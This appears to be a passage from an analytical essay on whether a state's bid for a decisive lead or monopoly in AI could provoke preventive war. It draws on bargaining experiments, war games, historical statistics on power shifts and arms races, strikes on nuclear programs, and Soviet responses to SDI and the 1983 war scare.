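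A sense of fairness may also explain why many students kept the peace when the model predicted they would fight, since a player who gets all 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second still receives half of the total. But when war cost only one token, 65 percent of declining players rejected that same equal split, so any sense of fairness restrained them only when they had little to gain by fighting.

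The bottom row is the most relevant to nuclear powers, and it supports Fearon's view that a high cost of war makes preventive attacks unlikely. It is also somewhat reassuring for an American leader who is prepared to be generous. A leader who relied on the rival's fear of war and offered it the smallest acceptable share would resemble the rising players who offered 7 tokens.

### Promises, conversation and repetition

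If the commitment problem causes the fighting, a rising player who can make binding promises should be able to prevent it. Abbink and colleagues tested this by letting some rising players fix their second-stage offer in advance. The rate of war fell only from 57 to 44 percent. Many of these players made poor use of the option, promising less than the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from fighting in 42 percent of cases. Declining players fought 32 percent of the time when promised at least 11 tokens and 60 percent of the time when promised less.

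Declining players earned an average of 11.8 tokens when the rising players could make binding commitments and 10.2 when they could not, while the rising players earned almost the same either way. If this carried over to governments, a leading state might put off making such a commitment because it would make war less likely without making the state any richer.

Letting the two players exchange messages for two minutes before each round worked better, reducing the rate of war to 29 percent even though nothing they wrote was binding. Some pairs agreed to split the tokens equally in each stage, and declining players then accepted a first offer of 5 tokens about two-thirds of the time, compared with a third of the time without messages. A player who accepted 5 tokens was relying on a partner who would soon be much stronger to hand over another 5. In games without messages, a bare announcement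 of what the rising player planned to offer later made no measurable difference.

This result is more encouraging for diplomacy than the bargaining model, in which non-binding talk has no effect. But students who have agreed on a fair split, such as 5 tokens each, can easily tell what keeping the agreement involves. Two governments discussing superintelligence would have no obvious equivalent of that split.

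The two experiments appear to give opposite results on repeated dealings. In Tingley's game, a longer future made fighting more common. In Nanjing, players who kept the same partner for all 20 rounds fought 37 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent among players who changed partners. The results differ because Tingley's declining players stayed weak for the rest of the game, so a longer future gave them more to lose. In Nanjing, each round restored the original balance of power, so a declining player who had been cheated could retaliate in the next round. A decisive strategic advantage would by definition last, so Tingley's game is the better guide. Even in Nanjing, pairs that had fought in earlier rounds were more likely to fight again.

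In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) tested the commitment problem in the laboratory and found that it sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. This result does not prove that private information has no effect, but it fits Fearon's view that preventive war can happen without it. On that view, showing a rival exactly how an AI project is progressing would do little to calm it if the rival learned that it would soon be much weaker.

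### What students can tell us about governments

These experiments can use small stakes because the inequality depends on how the cost of war compares with the prize, and a few dollars can reproduce that ratio. Participants in the main Nanjing treatments earned about $10 each for an hour's work. But money on this scale cannot reproduce the dread of losing a city, and the students could not lose office, be overthrown or die. People who gamble freely in an experiment might be far more cautious when deciding whether to start a real war. Leaders who believe that their country's survival is at stake might also take risks that no student would take for $10.

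A larger difference is that the experimenters told everyone the odds. The declining player knew exactly when power would shift and by how much, and that a war would settle the dispute permanently. A government worried about a rival's AI could not be sure of any of this. The experiments therefore test how people behave under the bargaining model's conditions, but they don't test whether AI competition resembles the model.

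### Striking first out of fear

Some experiments isolate the fear of being attacked, which is the motive for preemption. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game in which two people at separate computers each have 1,500 yen and a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, costs the other 1,000 yen and disables the other's button. If neither presses within a minute, both keep all their money. Nobody can profit from attacking, so the only sensible reason to press is the suspicion that the other person will.

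Almost half of the participants attacked when both players had a working button. In a comparison group, only one player in each pair had a working button and so had no attack to fear, and only one of 26 participants pressed it.

This fear can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that two people who both decide to press are equally likely to be first. Someone who cares only about money then does better by pressing if the chance that the other will press is above 18 percent. Almost half did press, so the fear was justified. If all the players had expected each other not to press, they could have kept the peace.

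*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a later version that reduced the damage from an attack to 500 yen, which raises the threshold to 33 percent. Only 19 percent of the 176 Japanese students attacked, so attacking lost them money on average. Thirty percent of men attacked, compared with 5 percent of women. The experimenters had also divided the students into groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the students attacked members of the other group exactly as often as members of their own. This shows that people can attack out of fear without hostility, but it is weak evidence about governments with decades of grievances, because a taste in painters is a very weak basis for enmity.

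The button game exaggerates the reward for striking first because the victim can never hit back, whereas a state with second-strike capability could. The Nanjing students were never in danger of attack but often fought anyway. In a real crisis over AI, a government could be motivated by both the fear of a surprise attack and the fear of living under a much stronger rival. None of these experiments combines the two fears, so nobody knows whether they would simply add up or make each other worse.

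### Whether people believe assurances

Unlike laboratory games, survey experiments can identify the players. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that they were advising their government in a crisis in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened trouble if the United States refused and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam for five years, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

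Chinese superiority made respondents slightly less confident, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, that China would leave American forces alone after getting the islands. A Chinese record of keeping its word raised that confidence by about 0.35 points and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand, without making China's threat less believable. These results support Patell and Guest's argument that a reputation for restraint is worth having, and their worry that reassurance becomes harder as the leader grows stronger.

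Advocates of a commanding lead could cite one result from the same survey. Respondents who read that China was stronger were more willing to give in, because its strength made the threat more believable to a greater degree than it made the promise less believable. Cebul and colleagues warn that this may not always happen. Their respondents started out thinking that China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so there was plenty of room for more power to make the threat believable. When a state's threats are already believable, more power may mainly make its promises less believable. The United States is probably in that position with most of its adversaries.

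Giving up some islands is also a much smaller concession than accepting another country's permanent supremacy. The military advantage in the survey was an ordinary regional one, so a decisive advantage could change trust by far more than 0.2 points.

A threat can also make its target more stubborn. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence of such provocation in their survey experiments, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and concern for reputation cause it. The bargaining model does not include such motives, though they resemble those of the Nanjing students who paid to punish a mean offer. These motives are a reason to expect a bid announced in the language of dominance to meet more resistance than the change in power alone would justify.

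Patell and Guest's discussion of tying hands assumes that other countries punish a state that breaks its word. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) tested part of this assumption on 1,515 Americans. Participants read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s, and half of them also read that the build-up could be seen as breaking an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. For China, this information lowered the share who expected to believe its future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the share fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. However, a more detailed four-point scale detected a small loss of trust in Japan.

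If other countries' citizens are equally forgiving of their friends, America's allies might not punish the United States much for using AI to break a promise to China. China would then have good reason to doubt that fear of losing allies' trust would restrain the United States. Takei's respondents also still wanted to cooperate on shared problems with a country whose word they doubted, which weakens the penalty further.

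Everyone surveyed in these two studies was a member of the American public, but an American leader most needs to convince a small number of officials in Beijing. Cebul and colleagues cite research suggesting that political elites are more patient and better at thinking through an opponent's next moves. They expect elites to respond in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly. That seems reasonable for the effect of a good record but is less clear for the effect of power, because a member of the public who thinks mainly about the immediate threat may give in, while an official who looks further ahead may worry more about the next demand.

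### War games about an AI race

War games are less controlled than experiments but have richer settings. In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, participants act for governments and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It describes races as destabilizing. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development.

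These patterns fit the view that rivals have more options than accepting defeat or going to war. Games are good at revealing such options because players try moves that an analyst might never consider, but games are much worse at showing how likely those moves are. The designers have to decide how quickly AI improves, how large a lead must be to be decisive and how often theft or sabotage succeeds. In the bargaining model, those quantities determine whether an attack is rational. If the rules make the first superintelligence unbeatable, sabotaging the leader is a sensible response to those rules, but it is not evidence that they are right. Players may also expect a race because they know the game is about one.

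To measure the effect of a bid for monopoly, organizers would have to run the same scenario many times and have the leader declare a bid in a randomly chosen half of the games. Researchers calculated that the 2017 button experiment needed 160 participants to detect a 20-percentage-point difference in attack rates. If each war game produced one decision about whether to attack, a comparable test would take about 160 games, or roughly 15 years at the pace of Intelligence Rising.

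## Statistical studies of power shifts, arms races and preventive attacks

The historical record contains many more cases than war games could provide, although the conditions states faced were not assigned at random. Political scientists' databases list 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with over a thousand battle casualties, and about 2,300 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. These records are mainly evidence about the last two links of the causal chain, which are how states respond to a growing threat and whether their responses lead to war.

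### Power shifts and war

Preventive war depends on leaders' expectations, which databases of past events don't record. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) uses a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future power as a stand-in for those expectations. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it. This result supports Fearon's prediction and comes from about as direct a test as the historical record allows.

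The absolute risk can still be small, because wars are rare. If two rivals had a 1-in-500 chance of war in an ordinary year (an invented figure), a power shift that doubled the risk would raise it to 1 in 250.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated how many of the 79 wars were preemptive or preventive. The databases classify states as either content with the status quo or seeking to revise it, and Lindley assumed that a contented state would attack a revisionist one only out of fear. By this rule, about 23 of the wars (29 percent) were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on how he coded doubtful cases. This crude rule cannot separate preemption from prevention, because the data do not show how imminent the feared attack was. It also leaves out revisionist states that feared decline, such as Japan in 1941.

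Lindley found that frightened attackers had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, while revisionist attackers had at least twice the power of their victims. This is the study's most interesting result for AI, because it suggests that a commanding lead does not always deter a weaker state that is frightened enough. But the figures include only the weak states that attacked, so they don't show how many others faced a stronger rival and did not attack.

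The 29 percent figure is not the share of power shifts that end in war. Kim and Morrow (1992) gave a reason to expect most shifts to pass peacefully. If everyone can see a shift coming, the declining state makes concessions as its rival grows, so grievances never build up enough to cause a major war. They also saw no special significance in the rising state drawing level. Reaching 70 percent of the other side's strength should affect its demands in the same way as reaching 100 or 130 percent. The political scientist Jack Levy can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause a war. This fits Fearon's reading of 1914 and suggests that a bid for AI monopoly would be most dangerous when combined with an existing dispute, such as the one over Taiwan.

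But concessions take time, and most of the shifts in these samples were slow. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a model in which improbable but extreme shifts are the most dangerous, and many officials would probably describe superintelligence as such a shift. The paper's historical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, supports a different result of the model, that war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debts.

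The standard index of national power also omits AI capability. It combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. If a country built a superintelligence next year, its score would at first rise only because it was using somewhat more electricity.

### Arms races and war

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes involving great powers and reported that 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race became wars, compared with three of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted many pairs of countries from the two world wars separately, so those two conflicts supplied most of the 26 wars. Susan Sample later found that military buildups were associated with escalation in disputes between major powers before the Second World War, but not in the nuclear age.

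Studies like these have a deeper flaw, which Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, set out to fix. A sample made up of disputes leaves out every arms race that deterred a dispute from starting. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals have arms races and another 100 do not:

| | Pairs | Disputes | Wars | Wars per dispute | Wars per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
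| With an arms race | 100 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15% |
| Without an arms race | 100 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 20% |

In this invented example, arms races reduce the risk of war because they prevent so many disputes, but someone who looked only at the disputes would conclude that they more than double it. Gibler and colleagues therefore looked for arms races during rivalries whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which counts against the idea that building up strength usually keeps the peace.

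Comparing rivals with other rivals also only partly answers the objection that hostility causes both the arms race and the war, because some rivalries are much more bitter than others, and the bitter ones may produce more of both. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (Rider, 2013) found that arms races are most likely where states are competing over something that matters greatly to them. Rider also sees an arms race as a costly way for two uncertain governments to learn about each other. Without that uncertainty, they would prefer to settle the matter and save the money. On that view, an arms race is partly a symptom of an underlying quarrel, which would remain if the race stopped.

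The confounding matters less for AI than for an ordinary weapons program, because a declared bid for monopoly would both speed up the race and raise the stakes, the two suspected causes of conflict. Sample's result for the nuclear age is more reassuring, at least for as long as nuclear deterrence works.

### Coalitions against a leading power

The best statistical evidence in favor of a commanding lead comes from the history of alliances. After the Cold War, the United States was stronger than any state before it, yet the other great powers did not form a coalition against it, even though balance-of-power theory, in its usual form, predicts that they would.

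Levy and Thompson report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) that their 2005 research found European great powers regularly formed coalitions against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against weaker leading states. Their *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) compares Europe with the global maritime system over five centuries and finds almost the reverse pattern at sea. The more sea power one state held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were, and great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

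They explain this by what each kind of power can do to other states. A large army can cross a border, seize land, depose a government and impose a new political system, whereas a navy mostly protects trade. Levy and Thompson note that when the writer Norman Angell was asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism", he answered that only militarism encroached "on social and political freedom". Other states may resent the terms on which a sea power lets them trade, but they resent invasion much more. They also have reasons to join the leading sea power, including protection from a dangerous neighbour, access to its markets and a share of the spoils if it wins a war.

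Whether an AI leader would look more like Britain or Napoleon's France depends on how it uses its lead. Economically, it resembles a sea power because the most advanced AI requires huge investments before it earns anything. *Sea Power*, a study of more than two dozen navies in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, attributes the concentration of naval power to similarly high fixed costs. An American government that sells chips and models to most of the world and sets the technical standards is behaving much as Britain did. Many countries would prefer to be part of such a system.

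But the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could depose a foreign government without sending an army across any border. The threat of being overthrown led European states to form coalitions, and Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" would remind officials in Beijing of that threat. Levy and Thompson's findings therefore give advocates good grounds for thinking that the world would tolerate a large lead in AI, but much weaker grounds for thinking it would tolerate a bid for AI monopoly.

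States that don't form a coalition against the leader can still compete with it by building their own ships. The same study of navies found that arms competition at sea intensified periodically. China can likewise compete by building its own AI.

If European great powers left weaker leaders alone and united only against a state close to hegemony, then rivals' calm during a seven-month lead in AI is poor evidence of how they will behave later. European governments usually had years to notice a growing army and find partners. If AI went from useful to decisive within months, rivals might have no time to form a coalition and would have to choose among faster responses, such as sabotage.

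Advocates also expect the monopolist to keep the peace once it is in charge. *Gravitating toward War: Preponderance May Pacify, but Power Kills* (Hegre, 2008) offers mixed support for this. Two very unequal states may have less reason to fight each other, but larger and more powerful countries have more ability and more incentive to get into conflicts. A world with one extremely powerful state could therefore have fewer wars between equals while that state still used force often.

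### Attacks on nuclear programs

Nuclear weapons programs are the closest historical parallel to a bid for AI monopoly, because rivals knew that success might permanently change the balance of power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks took place during ongoing wars. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombers set back its production by a few months the next year. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. The United States bombed Iraqi facilities during the 1991 Gulf War and again in 1993 and 1998.

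Surprise attacks were much rarer. By 2012 Fuhrmann could name two, neither of which started a war: Israel's raids on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

Leaders considered such attacks far more often than they carried them out. President John F. Kennedy's administration discussed destroying Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. The United States came close to attacking North Korea in 1994, and William Perry, then secretary of defense, later wrote that it was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the North's nuclear program.

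Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that between 1941 and 2000 states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider attacking it, if they had fought the target before and if the target was a dictatorship. Every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic one, although four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, also built the bomb or considered it. Israel left Algeria's nuclear program alone, in part because the two countries had never fought a major war.

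The effect of past fighting is real but hard to measure precisely. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate it at 2.845 on their model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. In 2020, another team got the same estimate from the original data and code, which makes a calculation error unlikely but adds no new cases.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This seems to count against Fearon's view that preventive attacks are unlikely when war would do the attacker great harm, but individual cases support his view. The United States decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe. India held back partly for fear of condemnation, and President George W. Bush refused to have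 the United States bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Because the data include attacks that leaders seriously considered and then abandoned, they may understate how much such consequences mattered in the final decision. The study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so the retaliation in question was never nuclear.

States that already had the bomb came under attack much less:

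| Would-be attacker | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950s | Soviet Union | Some prominent Americans called for a strike |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | China | The government seriously considered a strike during a border crisis |
| Libya, 1981 | Israel | Libya looked for partners and found none |
| Iraq, 1991 | Israel | Iraq fired missiles at the Dimona plant during the Gulf War and missed |

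Fuhrmann's survey therefore contains one actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear facilities, which took place during a war and failed. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would have almost no precedent. Such attacks must be rare partly because most countries never have both a motive and the means, but the Soviet Union had both in 1969 and still did not strike.

The success of preventive strikes on nuclear programs has depended on the target. Iraq's and Syria's programs each relied on a single facility. In 2012 Fuhrmann listed six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy, and thought a strike on Iran was substantially less likely to succeed. Iran was still attacked in 2025 and 2026, so spreading a program over many sites does not rule out an attack. An AI project with a dozen data centres could also be attacked.

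Inspections were not enough to protect a program either. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, supplied by France and under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Israel bombed it anyway because it did not believe inspectors could keep Saddam Hussein from making plutonium there. Commercial data centres also have both civilian and military uses, and a hostile rival may trust an American explanation of their purpose about as little as Israel trusted Iraq's.

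Most of the nuclear cases involve a nuclear-armed state trying to stop a latecomer, whereas the fear with AI is that a rival will attack the leader. The United States considered striking China, the Soviet Union considered striking South Africa, and Israel struck Iraq and Syria. Egypt's 1967 plan to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor is a closer match for the AI case, but there are few others like it. The nuclear record is more informative about what happens after a country gains a monopoly. A country with an AI monopoly would have to keep others from building their own systems. Nuclear powers were sometimes willing to use force to keep others from getting nuclear weapons, but they often decided that it was not worth the risk.

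### The cases that are missing

The most provocative bids may be missing from the data. If the threat of attack deters states from starting visible programs, as Debs and Monteiro argue in *When do power shifts lead to war*, researchers will find neither a bid nor a war to record. Bids that succeeded in secret before anyone reacted won't be recorded as provocations either. If many governments have given up ambitious programs out of fear, the data understate both how dangerous an open bid would be and how well the threat of attack deters such bids.

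Some attacks are responses to suspected weapons programs that turn out not to exist, as in Debs and Monteiro's example of Iraq in 2003. Researchers who look for real shifts in power before a war would find none in such a case and would count the war as evidence against the preventive motive.

No past technology has had the effects that people predict for superintelligence. Even the atomic bomb did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. Estimates based on railways, battleships and reactors apply to AI only if governments respond to a much larger threat roughly as they did to smaller ones. They might respond far more strongly, or they might not believe in the threat until it is too late.

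The sample is also very small. Fuhrmann had only two surprise attacks to study. There would have been a third if Indira Gandhi had let the raid on Kahuta go ahead, and he thinks a war between India and Pakistan would quite possibly have followed.

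## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the 1983 war scare

Raids on reactors mostly show how strong states treat latecomers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was in a position closer to that of a country facing a bid for AI monopoly. It had nuclear weapons, and its stronger rival had announced a technology that might neutralize them, though it was still far from working.

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against ballistic missiles that he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), though most of the speech was about ordinary rearmament. The proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Reagan guessed in his diary that it might take 20 years or more. By the end of the century, the United States had spent over $60 billion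 on it without producing a usable system, according to the Center for History and New Media.

### Why a defence looked like a threat

Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, denied wanting military superiority but admitted that defences could look aggressive if a country combined them with offensive weapons. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, made that objection four days later in the newspaper *Pravda*. He argued that the United States would keep building offensive missiles alongside its defences, and that its real aim was to be able to strike first. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* summarized his argument that Soviet forces would then be unable to strike back.

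The argument holds even if the shield stops only some of the warheads. A shield that can stop 1,000 warheads is nearly useless against a first strike of 8,000, because 7,000 get through. But a country that has just suffered a first strike might be able to fire only 1,500, and the same shield would stop two-thirds of those. American analysts reasoned in the same way about Soviet defences. In an intelligence estimate from the period, quoted in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017), they judged that Moscow would have little confidence in its missile defences against a full American attack, but would value them against a weakened retaliation.

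The United States was also developing two very accurate missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5. Leaders in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, feared that these would destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike and that SDI would stop the rest.

### From RYaN to the Euromissiles

The KGB was already looking for signs of a surprise attack when Reagan gave his speech. In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American government was preparing for war and might strike first, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The KGB named its search RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

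RYaN included a computer model of the balance of power. According to the Board's sources, the model scored the United States at 100. KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union was safe with a score of 60 and dangerously weak below 40, and by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. They assumed the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, so a low score would have alarmed them even if American missile crews had done nothing unusual. The KGB was in effect trying to measure the relative decline that makes preventive war tempting in Fearon's model.

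Nobody disputes the main events of 1983:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The KGB orders its posts in NATO countries to watch for preparations for a nuclear attack |
| March 23 | Reagan announces SDI |
| March 27 | Andropov replies in *Pravda* |
| September 1 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner that has strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board |
| September 26 | Soviet satellites wrongly report that American missiles are on their way |
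| November 7–11 | NATO holds Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons |
| Late November | The United States begins deploying new medium-range missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walk out of arms control talks |

The new missiles, often called Euromissiles, were cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes, compared with about 30 for missiles launched from the United States. Soviet fear of the missile rested partly on an overestimate of its range. Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres, but it was only 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

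### Whether Soviet leaders expected an attack

The Advisory Board took the scare seriously. Its staff read hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and drew on information from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. The staff found that during Able Archer, Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them and flown more than 36 intelligence missions. Soviet forces had also suspended other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that the Soviets were worried but found it hard to say how worried. American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

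Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a 12-year campaign for its release. They call it the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real. Censors have blacked out almost all of the report's evidence from intercepted communications.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, objects that this is mostly Western evidence about Soviet thinking. Miles relies on the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, Soviet officials' memoirs and interviews, and records of meetings of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. In these sources Able Archer looks routine. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave it little more than a page, and East Germany's best spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. RYaN was still unfinished. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence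 told East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but spent its first meeting after Able Archer on domestic business.

The false alarm in September also counts against the idea that Soviet commanders were primed for war. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided almost at once that it was an error, and the General Staff accepted his judgment. Miles argues that officers who expected an attack would have challenged him.

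Miles has the better evidence on whether Moscow came close to ordering a strike. Nobody has produced a document in which a Soviet leader considered attacking because of Able Archer. But the KGB's archives are still closed, and retired generals may not want to admit that they panicked. One of Miles's arguments also depends on an uncertain date. Miles writes that the Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, which would be unlikely if the Soviets feared an attack. But the Advisory Board says the suspension of flights lasted until November 10 and the alert was over by November 11, the exercise's last day.

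The Board also wanted analysts to weigh each explanation of Soviet behaviour by its probability and by the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if there had been only a one-in-ten chance that Soviet leaders feared an attack, treating their fear as propaganda could have been disastrous. In 1984 American intelligence had told Reagan that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Reagan had been less sure a week after Able Archer, when he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack.

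The dispute is about preemption, because it concerns whether Soviet leaders thought an attack was imminent. A bid for AI monopoly would mainly create a preventive motive, and Miles's own sources contain plenty of evidence of such a motive. When the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers met in November 1983, they discussed the coming era of Western superiority without suggesting that NATO was about to strike. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were not willing to start a war. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". Fearon's declining state similarly fears the peace it will have to accept.

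### How much of the scare was due to SDI

SDI can't have started the scare, because RYaN preceded it by about two years. In 1980, when Jimmy Carter was president, the Soviet navy was already shortening the time its submarines needed to launch missiles. The Advisory Board traces Soviet anxiety back to the collapse of détente in the late 1970s and American plans for more accurate missiles. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, also points to the memory of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941.

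Soviet planners were not yet occupied with SDI in 1983. Reagan did not formally establish the program until January 1984. The Soviet commission that oversaw the arms industry met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig finds no meeting devoted to anything connected with SDI. The Soviet negotiators walked out in November because of the Euromissiles. SDI probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the United States was seeking superiority, but all the other events of that autumn would probably have happened even if Reagan had never given the speech. The years from 1985 to 1987 are a better guide to SDI's effects.

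### What Moscow did about SDI

Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the party's secretary for the defence industry. Soon after the speech, a commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied lasers and other beam weapons and judged that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The arms industry still asked for a program to match SDI. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages. D-20 covered missile defences on the ground, and SK-1000 covered missile defences and anti-satellite weapons in space.

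Much of this was old work under a new name. SK-1000 included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite then in development, even the Mir space station, probably because a link to SDI made funding easier to get. The leadership did not commit to deploying anything. It wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case it was needed. Work on Skif, a laser weapon for use against satellites, did speed up. Engineers rushed to build a mock-up that could fly by 1986, although they had no suitable laser to put in it.

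Soviet planners later found cheaper ways to respond. A missile is easiest to hit while its engines are burning, so they studied engines that would burn for less time. They also considered rotating missiles in flight so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. Another idea was to fit one large missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the defence more targets. Other weapons would attack the American satellites. By Soviet estimates, the main package of anti-satellite projects would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. Most of these ideas used proven technology, and the Soviet Union could keep them in reserve until the United States deployed a missile defence.

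In terms of the bargaining model, the countermeasures kept the expected shift in power small, so Soviet leaders had no need to attack a shield they could expect to penetrate.

### The offer to share

Reagan answered the charge that he wanted a first-strike capability by saying that the United States could share its defences with the Soviet Union. He raised the idea within days of the speech and repeated it to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, at their summits in Geneva that year and in Reykjavik in October 1986. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously because the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment or milking machines.

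This was a fair point, because a government that was restricting exports of ordinary machinery was promising to give away its most advanced military technology. The promise was weaker still because future presidents would have had to keep it. Reagan had to leave office in January 1989, and he estimated that the system would not be ready until 2003 or later. Patell and Guest's two obstacles to reassurance, changes in power and changes in intentions, both applied.

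Even if the United States had fully kept its promise to share missile defenses, this might not have reassured the Soviet Union. If each side had a shield that could stop 1,000 warheads, the side that struck first would face a weakened retaliation, and its shield would stop a larger share of it. The Americans would also have known the weaknesses of a system they had designed.

### Whether SDI provoked Moscow or pressed it into concessions

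At Reykjavik Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory. Admirers of SDI see the offer as proof that the program worked, arguing that Soviet leaders realized they could not afford a new technological race and had to make concessions. Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, believes that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War, but he was its first chief scientist and so is not a neutral judge.

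Podvig reads the documents differently and finds no sign that Soviet leaders ever considered trading missiles for limits on SDI. They already wanted missile cuts, but they thought it unsafe to reduce their missiles while the United States built defences against them, so they sought limits on SDI. On this reading, SDI was an obstacle to an agreement that both sides might otherwise have reached sooner. Podvig also finds no evidence that the response to SDI added much to the burden of Soviet military spending.

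Events after Reykjavik support this view. Two days after the summit ended, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. In 1987 it approved the cheaper programs, stopped pressing its objections to SDI and signed a treaty abolishing medium-range missiles, including the Euromissiles. If fear of SDI had driven the concessions, they should have become harder to get as the fear faded. The order of events fits Podvig's view imperfectly, since Gorbachev separated the talks on medium-range missiles from SDI in February 1987, months before the Politburo approved the programs. But the programs had taken shape by the end of 1986, so Gorbachev probably already knew that affordable countermeasures existed.

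However, Kataev's papers come from the part of the government that managed weapons, so a more general fear of falling behind in technology might have influenced Gorbachev without appearing in them. The Advisory Board reports that a group of technical experts had persuaded Andropov, Gorbachev's patron, that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind the United States. SDI may have reinforced that belief even if nobody in Moscow thought the shield would work.

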